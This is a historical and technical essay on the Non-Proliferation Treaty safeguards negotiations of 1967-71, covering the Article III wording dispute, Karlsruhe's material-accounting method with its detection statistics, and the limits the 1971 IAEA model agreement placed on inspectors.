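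On 9 November Roshchin offered to accept everything else if the Americans rearranged that sentence. In his version, states would accept safeguards "in accordance with" the IAEA's statute and system, as set forth in an agreement. The American wording required the agreement to fit the IAEA's system, which left the negotiators some freedom over the safeguards, whereas the Soviet wording applied the requirement directly to the safeguards. John Leddy, who headed the State Department's European bureau, thought the Soviet wording would force Euratom to accept the IAEA's system as it stood and rule out verification. Foster privately advised Rusk to take the offer, but Rusk sided with Leddy. British officials considered the difference one of presentation, and American officials summed up their view as "within a comma of agreement".

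The comma mattered because the parties disagreed about who would inspect. On 13 November the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the American ambassador that the Euratom countries were trying to escape "honest" verification and that the IAEA would only be checking papers. Eight days later Bonn sent Washington a long note with further demands. After reading it, Fisher told Rusk that the Germans seemed to think verification meant the IAEA could have no inspectors at all on Euratom territory. He argued that the United States could not defend this position because it would amount to telling the world that the West refused inspection. Kiesinger later indicated that a friendlier letter of his to Johnson had replaced the note, so Washington never had to answer it, and the disagreement remained unresolved going into the later negotiations.

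By December some American officials were ready to give up on compulsory inspection. Philip Farley, a senior State Department official, proposed an article that merely called safeguards desirable. He argued that the treaty's inspectors would see only declared plants and that a determined government could build a secret one. Henry Owen, the department's head of policy planning, suggested doing the same if Moscow had not accepted the November draft by 15 January. Fisher's agency replied that countries such as Egypt and Israel would go on suspecting each other if nobody inspected them, and that Congress had been promised safeguards.

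### Inspecting the inspecting powers

Bonn had asked from the beginning that the nuclear powers open their civil plants to inspection too, so that American and British competitors would run the same risk to their secrets. Inspection also takes up staff time and can interrupt production, and the competitors would share that burden. Bonn would also gain some protection against excessive inspection, because a government whose own companies had to admit IAEA inspectors would have less reason to press for intrusive rules. In October Foster used a version of this argument to reassure the West German ambassador. He said that if the United States put its civil plants under IAEA safeguards, Euratom would not have to accept more than the Americans did.

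Washington had been considering an offer since March and asked the British to join it. At that stage it planned to exclude its uranium enrichment plants because it did not want the technology to spread. American officials thus assumed that an inspector could learn something valuable by visiting such a plant, which was Bonn's argument about its own centrifuges.

President Johnson made the offer public on 2 December 1967. Once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. Brandt called the American announcement an important step towards equality. The Soviet Union made no such offer, and France stayed outside the treaty.

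The offers committed the two governments to less than it seemed. They were voluntary, and each government decided which plants affected its security. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, the two countries had about as many eligible plants as all the states without nuclear weapons combined, and inspecting every one would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia therefore proposed full inspections only at plants of advanced design or plants sensitive in international competition, and West Germany, Italy and Japan agreed. This kept the part of the offers that mattered commercially to Bonn.

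The American agreement with the IAEA took effect only in December 1980. The United States listed more than 200 eligible plants, and the IAEA first chose to inspect two power reactors and a fuel factory. The agreement let Washington remove a plant from the list if it became relevant to national security. But from 1983 to 1985, IAEA inspectors made unannounced visits to the machine halls of a new American centrifuge plant, the kind of plant Bonn had most wanted to protect at home.

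### The settlement of January 1968

On 15 January Roshchin asked Fisher whether the United States would formally state that safeguards under the November wording could only be IAEA safeguards. Washington would not use that phrase. Instead it added a sentence to the three guiding principles it planned to announce with the article, requiring any agreement to enable the IAEA to give assurance that no material was going into weapons. Under the principles, states could also negotiate through an international organisation they belonged to, and the IAEA should use existing records and safeguards to avoid duplicating work, as long as it could still satisfy itself that nothing was missing.

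Two days later Fisher offered the rest of the bargain: the Americans would accept the Soviet clause on the treaty's duration if the Soviets accepted the safeguards article of 2 November. Roshchin agreed on the morning of 18 January, and that afternoon the two powers presented identical drafts in Geneva. Observers there were astonished, and one told a German newspaper that Brussels would probably have made further concessions if Moscow had held out.

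American officials thought the Soviets had given way because further delay threatened the treaty. A conference of states without nuclear weapons was due in August, and Moscow may have expected it to produce many new demands. The West's refusal to change its wording mattered too. If the officials were right, Bonn's delays had increased its bargaining power, although they had also brought the treaty close to collapse.

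### What the agreed words allowed

The article does not mention Euratom. Paragraph 4, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, requires states to conclude their agreements "either individually or together with other States". When the two powers presented the draft, Fisher said that this allowed the IAEA to make an agreement with another international organisation, while Roshchin spoke only of international control by the IAEA. Each could therefore defend the same wording at home. The Euratom states could now seek a joint agreement with the IAEA, but they had no guarantee of its terms.

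The article limits safeguards to material less completely than Bonn wanted. It applies them to "source or special fissionable material", meaning uranium and thorium in natural or depleted form, and substances such as plutonium and enriched uranium. It no longer describes plants as a separate object of inspection. But the material is inside the plants, and on 2 November Fisher had assured Roshchin that the Americans did not mean to prevent "appropriate and necessary inspection of facilities". The agreements with the IAEA would have to settle how far an inspector could look around while checking the material.

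The phrase about strategic points appears in the preamble of the *Treaty On The Non Proliferation Of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), where the parties express support for research and development to further the principle of "safeguarding effectively the flow" of nuclear materials, using instruments and other techniques "at certain strategic points". A strategic point is a place in a plant, fixed in advance, where inspectors can get the information they need by measuring or watching the material. The preamble promises support for developing this method for use within the IAEA's system, but does not oblige the IAEA to adopt it. Paragraph 3 of the article refers back to the principle, but only at the end of a passage about international trade in nuclear material and equipment.

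The final text was still a useful gain for Bonn. The September draft would have written the IAEA's general procedures for plants into the treaty. The final text pointed towards a different method, and Fisher said publicly that the IAEA could change its system without a treaty amendment.

### The condition for ratifying

Kiesinger was disappointed with Article III and with the treaty's duration, and West Germany did not sign when the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It signed on 28 November 1969, a few weeks after Brandt became chancellor, and handed over a note and a statement explaining how it understood the treaty. *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975*, a web page by IALANA, an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear weapons, reproduces both in English.

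Several points in the statement went beyond the treaty's wording. In point 14, Bonn insisted that "the safeguards shall only be applied to source and special fissionable material" and must follow the principle of checking its flow at certain strategic points. The treaty's sentence on material does not contain the word "only", and its preamble merely encourages the principle that Bonn made a requirement. In point 13, Bonn demanded that agreements between the IAEA and Euratom rest on verification and leave Euratom's political, scientific, economic and technical tasks unaffected. It also asked for a division of costs that would not unfairly burden states without nuclear weapons (point 16). In point 18, it stressed that the American and British offers were vital and hoped that other nuclear powers would follow.

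West Germany backed these demands with point 17, which said it did not intend to ratify until Euratom and the IAEA had concluded an agreement that met points 13 to 16 "both in form and substance" and was compatible with the Euratom treaty. The condition also covered point 15, which left each state to decide which exported equipment required safeguards.

The Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments, not Bonn, proposed signing first and ratifying later in 1967, and Fisher considered the idea legally sound. At the time, Brandt dismissed ratification reservations as a "makeshift" because he wanted the protection in the treaty itself. By 1969 the text was final, and postponing ratification was the strongest means of pressure West Germany had left.

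The treaty's timetable made it easy for West Germany to wait, because its deadline for a safeguards agreement did not start until it ratified. A state that ratified late had to begin negotiations with the IAEA no later than the day it ratified, and the agreement had to take effect within eighteen months. When Foster recommended the "Soviet" draft to Washington in September 1967, he had already pointed out that the Euratom states could start talks at once and withhold ratification if the talks went badly. Bonn had also reserved the right to decide whether an agreement met its terms.

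## How can a plant be checked at a few points instead of everywhere?

Inspectors can check a plant from a few points if they measure all the nuclear material that enters and leaves it and make sure none can leave by another route. The treaty's preamble encouraged this approach and Bonn insisted on it, but neither explained how to do it. Scientists at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre had been working out the details since 1967 under the physicist Wolf Häfele, who also directed the centre's fast breeder project.

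According to Küntzel's *Bonn und die Bombe*, the West German government's ideal inspector was like a gas man who reads a flat's meter without going inside. In confidential papers from 1967, the Foreign Office referred to "black boxes" on the chimney. A fuel plant is harder to check than a flat's gas supply because material could leave through many openings and the operator runs most of the instruments, whereas a gas company owns the meter and knows which pipe supplies the flat. The inspector also has to allow for the possibility that the operator, or the government behind it, is diverting material.

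### Doors, meters and stocktaking

*On Modern Safeguard in the Field of Peaceful Application of Nuclear Energy* (Gmelin, Gupta and Häfele, 1968) sets out the Karlsruhe method. They thought it practically impossible to find a hidden weapons factory, so they argued that inspectors should watch the material such a factory would need. If every civil plant were perfectly tight, with one door for fuel to enter and one for it to leave, nobody would have to measure anything. Inspectors could check the walls once, during construction, and then only watch the doors.

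This nearly works for a reactor, whose fuel assemblies are large, but small amounts of plutonium solution or powder might still be carried out of a reprocessing or fuel plant. Inspectors there also have to measure the flow of material at strategic points. Gmelin and colleagues wanted to start with only the entrances and exits, and to add points inside a plant only where those measurements were not good enough.

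An extra measuring point helps because some material is always in the tanks and pipes, where no meter registers it. If someone removes part of it, the inspector finds out only when the operator next takes stock. The extra point divides this material into smaller portions, but it also brings the inspector further into the plant. Von Baeckmann, Gmelin and colleagues (1968), in *Fissile Material Flow Control at Strategic Points in a Reprocessing Plant*, considered adding one after the stage that separates the plutonium from the uranium and most of the radioactive waste. From there on, the plutonium is easy to handle and therefore easy to steal, but it is also easy to measure accurately. They therefore expected a thief to turn to the earlier, highly radioactive stages, where removing anything is much harder.

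Measurement errors accumulate, so from time to time the operator must measure how much material the plant actually contains. A reprocessing plant can do this by flushing its contents out past the exit meter. Gmelin and colleagues noted that operators expected to flush their equipment about twice a year anyway, and that inspectors would not need to enter the process area to watch.

The choice of measuring points also protected reactor designs. To calculate to within 1 or 2 per cent how much plutonium a reactor has made, an inspector would need to know how the power varies across the core, how the operator loads the fuel and moves the control rods, and much else about the design. Gmelin and colleagues called this "a dead end road". They proposed that inspectors confirm that the used fuel reaches the reprocessing plant and measure the plutonium there, once acid has dissolved the fuel.

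They also estimated how small a cost increase could lose a manufacturer an order. If the cost of making a kilogram of breeder fuel rose from $100 to $130, the owner of a large breeder would lose the equivalent of $8.6 million over the reactor's lifetime. The whole power station would cost about $100 million, and competing bids usually differed by no more than $5 million. A manufacturer could therefore lose a sale if inspectors slowed down its fuel factory or passed its methods to a rival.

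Gmelin and colleagues also wanted a numerical standard in the paper. The safeguards authority would declare itself satisfied if, for example, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that the balance closed to within 2 per cent. They thought the main fault of the existing systems was that none had such a standard, so an inspector could always ask to see more. But a percentage permits larger losses in larger plants. Two per cent of a tonne of plutonium is 20 kilograms, enough for three bombs of the Nagasaki type.

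Some elements of the Karlsruhe group's method came from elsewhere. In a survey for a government-funded study of nuclear power, *Konsequenzen des großtechnischen Einsatzes der Kernenergie in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, Avenhaus (1978), a statistician at the centre, traces the combination of accounting, containment and surveillance to a 1967 paper that Bennett and Granquist presented at a symposium in the United States. He adds that accounting prevailed because it best met the wishes of the states without nuclear weapons, which wanted a reason for every measure, equal treatment of all plants and fixed rules. A rule for comparing numbers meets these conditions much more easily than an inspector's impression does.

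### Striking the balance

To apply the method, inspectors and the operator divide the plant into areas and keep a separate account for each. At the end of a period, usually some months, they compare what the books predict with what the operator finds:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose an area starts with 20 kilograms of plutonium, receives 250 and ships 246. According to the books, 24 kilograms should remain. If the operator finds only 22, the MUF is 2 kilograms.

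A positive MUF does not prove theft. *Development of Safeguards Procedures for a Reprocessing Plant* (Hagen, Nentwich et al., 1970) lists four innocent causes: instruments that consistently read too high or too low, plutonium stuck to the inside of the equipment, unmeasured losses, and misread gauges. The MUF can also be negative, meaning that the plant seems to hold more than it should. A MUF of zero does not prove that everything is there either, because a measurement error in the opposite direction can hide a loss of the same size.

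The inspector therefore needs a rule for deciding when a MUF is too large to be an accident. Avenhaus treats this as a statistical test. If nobody has taken anything, the MUF should vary around zero, and its typical size, the standard error σ, depends on the accuracy of the measurements. If the errors in the opening stock, the flows and the closing stock are independent of one another, their variances add up:

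σ² = variance of opening stock + variance of flows + variance of closing stock

The inspector then picks an alarm level. A low level produces many false alarms, and a high one lets more thefts through. Once he has decided how many false alarms he will accept, the probability of detecting a loss of M kilograms is

probability of detection = Φ(M/σ − z)

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value, and z depends on the false-alarm rate. For a rate of 5 per cent, z is 1.645.

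If a plant processes 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, measures the total flow to 1 per cent, and has stocktaking errors small enough to ignore, σ is 10 kilograms. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a MUF of 16.5 kilograms sets off the alarm. A loss of exactly that amount would trigger it only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to reduce the MUF as to increase it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss must be another 16.5 kilograms larger, or about 33 kilograms in all, which is enough for five Nagasaki bombs.

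The alarm would catch a loss of six kilograms, enough for one such bomb, only 15 per cent of the time. The inspector could raise this to 95 per cent by lowering the alarm level, but then a plant with nothing missing would set off the alarm in about 85 years out of 100.

The inspector can detect smaller sudden losses if the operator takes stock more often. If the operator does so every three months, each balance covers 250 kilograms. At the same 1 per cent, σ falls to 2.5 kilograms, and the inspector has a 95 per cent chance of detecting a sudden loss of about 8 kilograms. But the operator has to interrupt production four times a year, two more times than routine flushing would require. With four tests a year, an honest operator also has almost a one in five chance of at least one false alarm. To bring that chance back to 5 per cent, the inspector must raise the alarm level, and the detectable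 loss grows to nearly 10 kilograms.

### Errors that cancel and errors that repeat

Whether these figures are realistic depends on whether the 1 per cent error varies randomly between measurements or is the same in all of them. Suppose the 1,000 kilograms pass through the plant in 100 batches of 10 kilograms. If the operator measures each batch with an independent random error of 1 per cent, the high and low readings largely cancel out. The error on the yearly total is then only about 1 kilogram, and the inspector can detect a loss of about 3.3 kilograms. But if a badly calibrated tank makes every batch look 1 per cent too large, the errors add up to 10 kilograms. The example's figure of 33 kilograms therefore applies to a plant where all the year's measurements share the same error.

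Frequent balances also help less when measurement errors repeat. If the operator recalibrates the instruments before each quarter, the four balances have independent errors, and the inspector can combine them into a more accurate yearly total. If the same faulty calibration is used all year, combining them improves accuracy much less. Someone who takes 8 kilograms at once would probably set off the alarm, but someone who takes 2 kilograms each quarter has only a 20 per cent chance of setting it off the first time. Later balances contain the same error and the same loss, so they give the same result.

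The Karlsruhe group's early estimates assumed that measurement errors mostly cancel. Von Baeckmann and colleagues simulated the reprocessing of 1,050 kilograms of plutonium, with measurements at the plant's entrance accurate to 1 per cent. They calculated a total uncertainty of 6.8 kilograms, defined as four standard errors, so one standard error was 1.7 kilograms, or 0.16 per cent of the plutonium. An inspector could then detect a loss of about 5.6 kilograms. If every measurement shared the same 1 per cent error, the loss would have to be roughly six times larger to be detected.

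The simulation also showed which measurements matter most. In a smaller campaign with 132 kilograms of plutonium, the tank of dissolved fuel at the entrance contributed 1.26 kilograms of uncertainty, again expressed as four standard errors. The solution there is highly radioactive, and its volume is difficult to measure. Acid that the plant reuses contributed 0.45 kilograms, although it carried only an eighth of the plutonium. The finished product carried 99 per cent of the plutonium but contributed just 0.27 kilograms, because the operator can measure it to 0.2 per cent. Waste had the least accurate measurements but contained so little plutonium that it contributed only 0.10 kilograms. Von Baeckmann and colleagues concluded that the effort should go into the entrance tank.

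By 1978 Avenhaus was giving more weight to errors that repeat from one measurement to the next. He wrote that they are harder to detect than random errors and that they determine the accuracy of a total based on many measurements. His example was a factory in Hanau that made reactor fuel from about 600 tonnes of uranium a year, enriched to 3 per cent at most. If the operator could estimate the uranium inside the machines to within 10 per cent, the yearly balance had a standard error of 1.2 tonnes. If the estimate for some of the equipment was good only to within 50 per cent, the standard error rose to 2.3 tonnes. Even in the better case, a loss would have to reach about four tonnes for the inspector to be 95 per cent sure of noticing it. Such a loss is less alarming than losing the same percentage of plutonium, because this uranium would need further enrichment before it could be used in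 a weapon.

Avenhaus also considered whether an operator would do better to hide a theft by falsifying the records or by leaving them alone and relying on the inaccuracy of the balance. Inspectors can catch falsified records by measuring a random sample of items again. For the Hanau factory, he calculated that 100 inspector-days a year would give a 93 per cent chance of discovering records falsified to hide one tonne. But for any theft below four tonnes, the operator's best choice was not to falsify anything. Extra inspectors checking the records would then make little difference, because the inaccuracy came mainly from the operator's estimate of what was in the machines.

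### A plan for the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant

The IAEA commissioned a study of how the method would work in practice at WAK, a small reprocessing plant then under construction at Karlsruhe. Hagen and colleagues completed the study in April 1970, planning for 40 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The chemical process would take place in a row of 14 concrete cells. The study proposed three strategic points: the pool where spent fuel arrived, an inspection room for the chemical process, and the stores for products and waste.

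A technician working for the inspectors would check the seal on each transport cask arriving at the pool, count the fuel assemblies, and read their identification marks through the operator's underwater telescope. Nobody would measure plutonium there, because it was still inside the fuel.

A fuel assembly became difficult to track when it left the pool and entered the first cell, because it could no longer be counted as a single item and was not measured again until it had dissolved. To cover this gap, Hagen and colleagues proposed an instrument on the underwater crane to record each load and radiation monitors on the outside of the cell. They also proposed sensors on the pipes to detect liquid flowing where it should not, and a television camera to watch the dissolving tank.

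Signals from these devices would go to the inspection room, which did not exist yet, on the outer side of the building. There, the inspector would also read the level, density and temperature of the liquid in the entrance tank and calculate how much solution it held. A laboratory would determine the plutonium content from samples. To stop the operator from substituting a weaker sample, the inspector would mark the empty bottles, deliver them in a sealed box and follow them on camera, and a device in the laboratory would record when each sample arrived.

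At the product store, the inspector's staff would be present whenever the operator filled a bottle with plutonium solution. They would weigh the bottle empty and full, take a sample and seal it. They would check the waste before it left the site.

The chemical separation and purification took place between the entrance tank and the product bottles, and a competitor would have learned most from these steps. The study classed them as unimportant for safeguards, so inspectors had no reason to see them. Inspectors would still learn how much plutonium ended up in the waste, and from that how efficient the process was, but not how the operator achieved that efficiency.

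Hagen and colleagues estimated a standard error of about 150 grams for a campaign of 50 working days and 52 kilograms of plutonium. With that error, an inspector would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of half a kilogram. This estimate too assumed that measurement errors cancel out. The plant would measure each of 50 batches with an error of a little over 1 per cent, which gave an error of only 0.16 per cent on the total input. But if a faulty calibration made every measurement 1 per cent too high, it would add half a kilogram to the measured total. Hagen and colleagues acknowledged that such errors grow in proportion to the amount measured and that their size is normally unknown.

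They also overstated what a good balance would prove. They wrote that if the MUF fell within the 95 per cent range, the inspector could say with 95 per cent probability that no material was missing. But the range only shows how often the MUF would fall within it when nothing is missing. The MUF would usually fall within it even if a thief had taken 100 grams.

They put the cost at about 473,000 marks a year, or roughly 3 per cent of the cost of reprocessing the fuel. The largest item was chemical analysis, at 275,000 marks. It would have been 350,000 if the laboratory had not mixed samples from several batches and analysed the mixture. *Use of Statistical Analysis for the Establishment of Material Balance*, by Gmelin, Gupta and Häfele, had already examined this technique, and it also considered letting inspectors use some of the operator's own data.

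The estimates came from researchers at the institute that had developed the method, and the company that would run the plant supplied the technical information. Both had an interest in the result. The plant had not started up, so nobody could compare the assumed accuracy with actual results. It opened in 1971, and the European Nuclear Society's *reprocessing plant Karlsruhe* puts its total output by 1990 at just over a tonne of plutonium from about 200 tonnes of fuel. At the planned 40 tonnes a year, it would have processed that much fuel in five years.

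Häfele's group applied the same ideas to factories that make fuel. Gupta, Gmelin and colleagues presented this work to an IAEA panel in Vienna in *Safeguards Measures and Efforts in Conceptual Fabrication Plants* (1969). Some co-authors came from a Euratom research institute and others from Alkem, a Karlsruhe company that worked with plutonium, so the industry whose secrets were at stake helped design the checks.

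### Instruments and inspectors

In 1968 Gmelin and colleagues expected to identify the strategic points within two years and develop tamper-proof instruments in perhaps four or five. The instruments would then gradually replace the inspectors "to the largest possible extent", and a computer would evaluate their readings. But Küntzel wrote in 1992 that, despite extensive research at Karlsruhe, nobody had developed instruments that could monitor the material on their own, and that inspectors had soon proved irreplaceable.

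Most of the devices proposed in the WAK study were standard products, but they would have to work in intense radiation and resist tampering by the plant's operators. Hagen and colleagues could not estimate how long it would take to develop versions that could do this. They found that purely technical protection for the measuring equipment in an existing plant was either expensive or unsatisfactory. Someone would therefore have to inspect the pipes and gauges at each measurement, for example by looking for damage to a special paint, which meant leaving the inspection room and visiting other parts of the plant.

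The instruments and other equipment would cost about 38,000 marks a year, and staff and laboratory work about ten times as much. Hagen and colleagues planned for one inspector and two technicians, with someone reading the recorders several times a day. The IAEA's existing rules already allowed inspectors to be present continuously in the largest reprocessing plants. The Karlsruhe plan also kept people on site, but restricted where they went and what they looked at.

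Seals and cameras pose a different problem, because they produce no quantity to enter in a material balance. Hagen, Nentwich and colleagues (1970), in *Die qualitativen Überwachungsmaßnahmen im Rahmen der Spaltstoffflußkontrolle*, tried to classify such "qualitative" measures and compare their performance with that of measurement. An unbroken seal can show that nobody has opened a container, but not how likely a thief is to find another way in.

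### The problem of large plants

In 1978, Avenhaus described large plants as a central unsolved problem. Measurement errors grow roughly in proportion to throughput, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. He did not expect instruments to become ten or a hundred times more accurate in the foreseeable future.

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan is an example of the scale he had in mind. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023) reports that at full capacity it would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year from 800 tonnes of fuel. Under the operator's latest plan, the plant would separate 0.6 tonnes in the second half of the fiscal year that starts in April 2027, and 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*, 2026). The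 2030 figure is about three times what the Karlsruhe plant separated in its whole life.

The table applies the calculation above to these quantities, with one balance a year, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and a 95 per cent chance of detection. One column assumes that all the year's measurements share a 1 per cent error. The other uses the 0.16 per cent from the Karlsruhe simulation, in which most errors cancel.

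| Plutonium a year | Detectable loss at 1% error | Detectable loss at 0.16% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg (the example) | 33 kg | 5 kg |
| 3,200 kg (Rokkasho, plan for 2030) | 105 kg | 17 kg |
| 6,600 kg (Rokkasho, full capacity) | 217 kg | 35 kg |

At planned output, a yearly balance could miss enough plutonium for several bombs even on the optimistic assumption. These calculations leave out seals, cameras and the presence of inspectors. The plant's actual errors will be known only once it runs, which may take some time. Its builders have postponed completion 27 times, and Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) quotes the governor of Aomori, the plant's prefecture, as saying that the current deadline of March 2027 "will definitely be delayed".

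More frequent balances would help, but no commercial plant could flush out its equipment often enough. With a 1 per cent error, the inspector can be 95 per cent sure of noticing a sudden loss of six kilograms only if each balance covers no more than about 180 kilograms. The operator would then have to take stock every three weeks at 3.2 tonnes a year, and every ten days at full capacity.

Hagen and colleagues had suggested a way to take stock without stopping the plant. Plutonium from different batches of fuel contains different proportions of isotopes, so when a new batch pushes the old material out, the change in the mixture at the exit shows how much was inside. They estimated the method's accuracy at between 2 and 10 per cent. In a plant with 100 kilograms of plutonium in its tanks and pipes, the error would be 2 to 10 kilograms at every stocktaking, again too large for inspectors to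 detect a loss of six kilograms.

Avenhaus saw two ways forward. Governments could redefine the goal, since they had not yet settled whether the amount that inspectors should be able to detect applied to a plant or a whole country, or to a year or a single balance. Or they could rely less on measurement and more on containment and direct inspection. He expected research to mainly follow the second course, but warned that it was difficult. Nobody could calculate how effective such measures were, so people would disagree about how much inspection was enough, and the demands could grow until the plants were no longer profitable, which the numerical method was supposed to prevent.

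## What limits did the model agreement of 1971 put on inspectors?

The model agreement normally restricted inspectors to a plant's strategic points and accounts, and it set a yearly maximum on the time they could spend there. It also let a government turn down individual inspectors and keep its most sensitive design documents in the country. In return, a state had to put all its civil nuclear material under safeguards, and the IAEA could ask for more access if ordinary inspections did not provide enough information.

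A committee of IAEA member states wrote the model agreement in Vienna in 1970 and 1971. The IAEA needed a standard text quickly because the first states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to start negotiating safeguards agreements within 180 days of the treaty taking effect. Specialists usually call the model agreement by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

### The committee

The IAEA's Board of Governors set up the committee at a meeting on 1 and 2 April 1970. The US State Department's *Telegram 1930 From the Embassy in Austria to the Department of State* (1970) describes how Spain, with Indian help, tried to have the committee revise the IAEA's whole safeguards system. The United States, Britain and Italy limited the committee to the treaty agreements. But Japan, Australia, South Africa and even Italy had shown sympathy for the Spanish idea, and the American mission expected many members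 to press for changes.

Nearly 50 states took part. The United States, the Soviet Union and the IAEA's own staff wanted to keep as much of the existing system as possible. Some states with little nuclear industry also preferred it, because they had already ratified and had a deadline to meet. West Germany and Japan wanted to replace it. Japan also insisted on being treated the same as Euratom's members. Britain, which was applying to join the European Community, mediated.

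Werner Ungerer, the chief West German negotiator, had proposed working towards revising the IAEA's rules as early as February 1967, and he came to Vienna with firm instructions from the cabinet's Defence Council. Myron Kratzer, who led the American delegation, had thought in 1967 that a written promise about refusing Soviet inspectors would satisfy Bonn. He had no clear instructions from Washington and largely improvised. Euratom had no seat, but its member states, including France, prepared their positions together. Every delegation knew that the IAEA would later have to reach an agreement with Euratom based on this text.

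Kratzer's delegation first proposed basing inspections on the time a state would need to make a bomb. The IAEA put this at ten days for plutonium from a reprocessing plant, so the operator would have had to take stock every ten days. The IAEA's staff suggested every three months as a compromise with the plants' economic interests. The committee put no interval in the text and made the aim of safeguards the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", without saying how soon or how much.

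Ungerer and Kratzer settled many of their differences in private, in restaurants, in the corridors of the IAEA and on a trip to a swimming pool. Kratzer said in 1986 that the basic compromise was between the Americans and the Germans. His delegation had wanted a result that satisfied the United States, and was confident it could persuade the Soviets afterwards. This is one negotiator's recollection and may exaggerate his role, but it fits what the British delegate, Peter Kelly, wrote at the time. Kelly wrote that delegates took their disputes out of the boardroom to the lounge and nearby restaurants, and that these informal talks became increasingly important.

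The Soviet delegation at first strongly opposed limiting inspectors to strategic points, but it largely stopped objecting after separate talks with the West Germans. Ozga attributes this to Bonn convincing Moscow that West Germany would not ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty without the limit. Moscow also had reason to be accommodating because Brandt's government was seeking better relations with the East.

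The committee finished on 10 March 1971, after 82 meetings. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for Negotiation* (1971), it had settled every difficult point without a vote. Published dates differ because the Board of Governors approved the committee's work in stages. Resolutions of 28 July 1970 and 23 February 1971 let the director general start negotiating from the earlier drafts, according to a note to the IAEA's *International Atomic Energy Agency Guidelines for Safeguards Agreements under Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1971). The Board approved the last part, on finance, on 20 April 1971, so the complete text dates from that day. In June 1971 it approved the first two agreements based on that text, with Finland and Austria.

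### Protecting secrets on paper

The IAEA's statute already forbade its staff to disclose industrial secrets. For the model agreement, the director general proposed a duty to take "every precaution" to protect them. Ozga found in the committee's records that several states thought this too weak, although Hungary warned that too much emphasis on light inspections could make them less effective. The final version, in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), forbids the agency to pass on anything it learns to any state, organisation or person. Only staff who need the information for their work may have it.

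One exception to the ban could have worried a West German company. The IAEA may give its Board of Governors specific information about safeguards in a country, but only as much as the IAEA needs to share to carry out its duties. The Board's members were governments, including the Soviet Union. A state could bring a claim for damage under international law, but the text gave companies no claim of their own.

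Other clauses limit what the IAEA learns in the first place. It may ask for only the minimum information it needs to do its job. That minimum is still considerable and includes a plant's capacity; the form, location and flow of its nuclear material; the general layout of the important equipment that handles the material; and how the operator measures and takes stock of it.

If a state regards some design documents as particularly sensitive, it can ask the IAEA to examine them on the state's own premises. The documents then do not go to Vienna, provided that the IAEA can easily examine them again. This answered the objection that even if a state turned away a Soviet inspector, Soviet officials at the IAEA's headquarters could still see a plant's drawings. An inspector could still remember what he read, but he would have no copy to lose or pass on.

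A state can also ask for a separate accounting area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors then treat the step as a closed box and check that what goes in matches what comes out plus what remains inside. The text says only that such an area "may" be established. It defines an accounting area as one where the operator can measure every transfer and can determine the stock inside when necessary. A company that wanted to hide a step therefore needed reliable measuring points on both sides and some way of taking stock, perhaps by emptying the equipment.

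### Choosing and restraining the inspectors

The IAEA must tell the state the name, nationality, qualifications and grade of each inspector it proposes, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state can refuse an inspector, or withdraw its consent later, without giving a reason, and the IAEA must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board. West Germany could therefore exclude every Soviet inspector as long as it accepted enough others.

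Inspectors may not operate any equipment or give orders to the plant's staff. They must ask the operator to empty a tank or take a sample. Officials of the state may accompany the inspectors as long as they do not delay them. The IAEA pays for any extra measurements or samples the inspectors want.

The IAEA must normally give 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most other plants. The notice has to name the inspectors and the areas they will visit. Japan wanted to abolish unannounced inspections, but the IAEA kept the right to make some routine visits, chosen at random, without notice. Where practicable, it is still supposed to tell the state from time to time in which general periods to expect them.

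A state can withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as fuelling a submarine reactor. It has to tell the IAEA, and safeguards resume when the material returns to civil use. The agency has no right to approve the military project or to learn anything classified about it.

### Where inspectors may go

A state and the IAEA agree on the details for each plant in confidential documents, including a facility attachment for each plant. Until they have agreed, inspectors checking the state's first declaration may go anywhere that the declaration or their own inspections show there is nuclear material. After that, routine inspectors may visit only the strategic points and see only the required records. Governments and companies therefore had a reason to finish the attachments quickly.

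Paragraph 116, the last in the text, defines a strategic point as a location selected when the IAEA examines the plant's design. Under normal conditions, the information that inspectors obtain and verify there, combined with the information from all the other strategic points, is "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. Strategic points may include any location where key measurements are made or where the IAEA uses seals or cameras.

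This definition describes strategic points by what they achieve. An operator could argue that inspectors had no right to go anywhere else in the plant because the attachment listed all the strategic points. An inspector who could not close the material balance could reply that the list was incomplete because the listed points had not given him sufficient information. The text would support both arguments. Kratzer and Ungerer had postponed this dispute until the IAEA negotiated over individual plants.

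The negotiators even described the selection of the points differently. Ungerer (1971), in *Safeguards*, one of five accounts by negotiators in the IAEA's magazine, wrote that the state and the IAEA would define the points jointly. A few pages later, Kratzer described them as locations that the agency selects in advance. The agreement's text supports both descriptions, because the IAEA uses the design information to select the points, but the state also has to accept the arrangement that puts them into effect. Ryukichi Imai, a Japanese nuclear engineer who took part, admitted that delegates had not always shared an understanding of what they had agreed to write. He thought that the detailed arrangements could easily change how the principles worked in practice.

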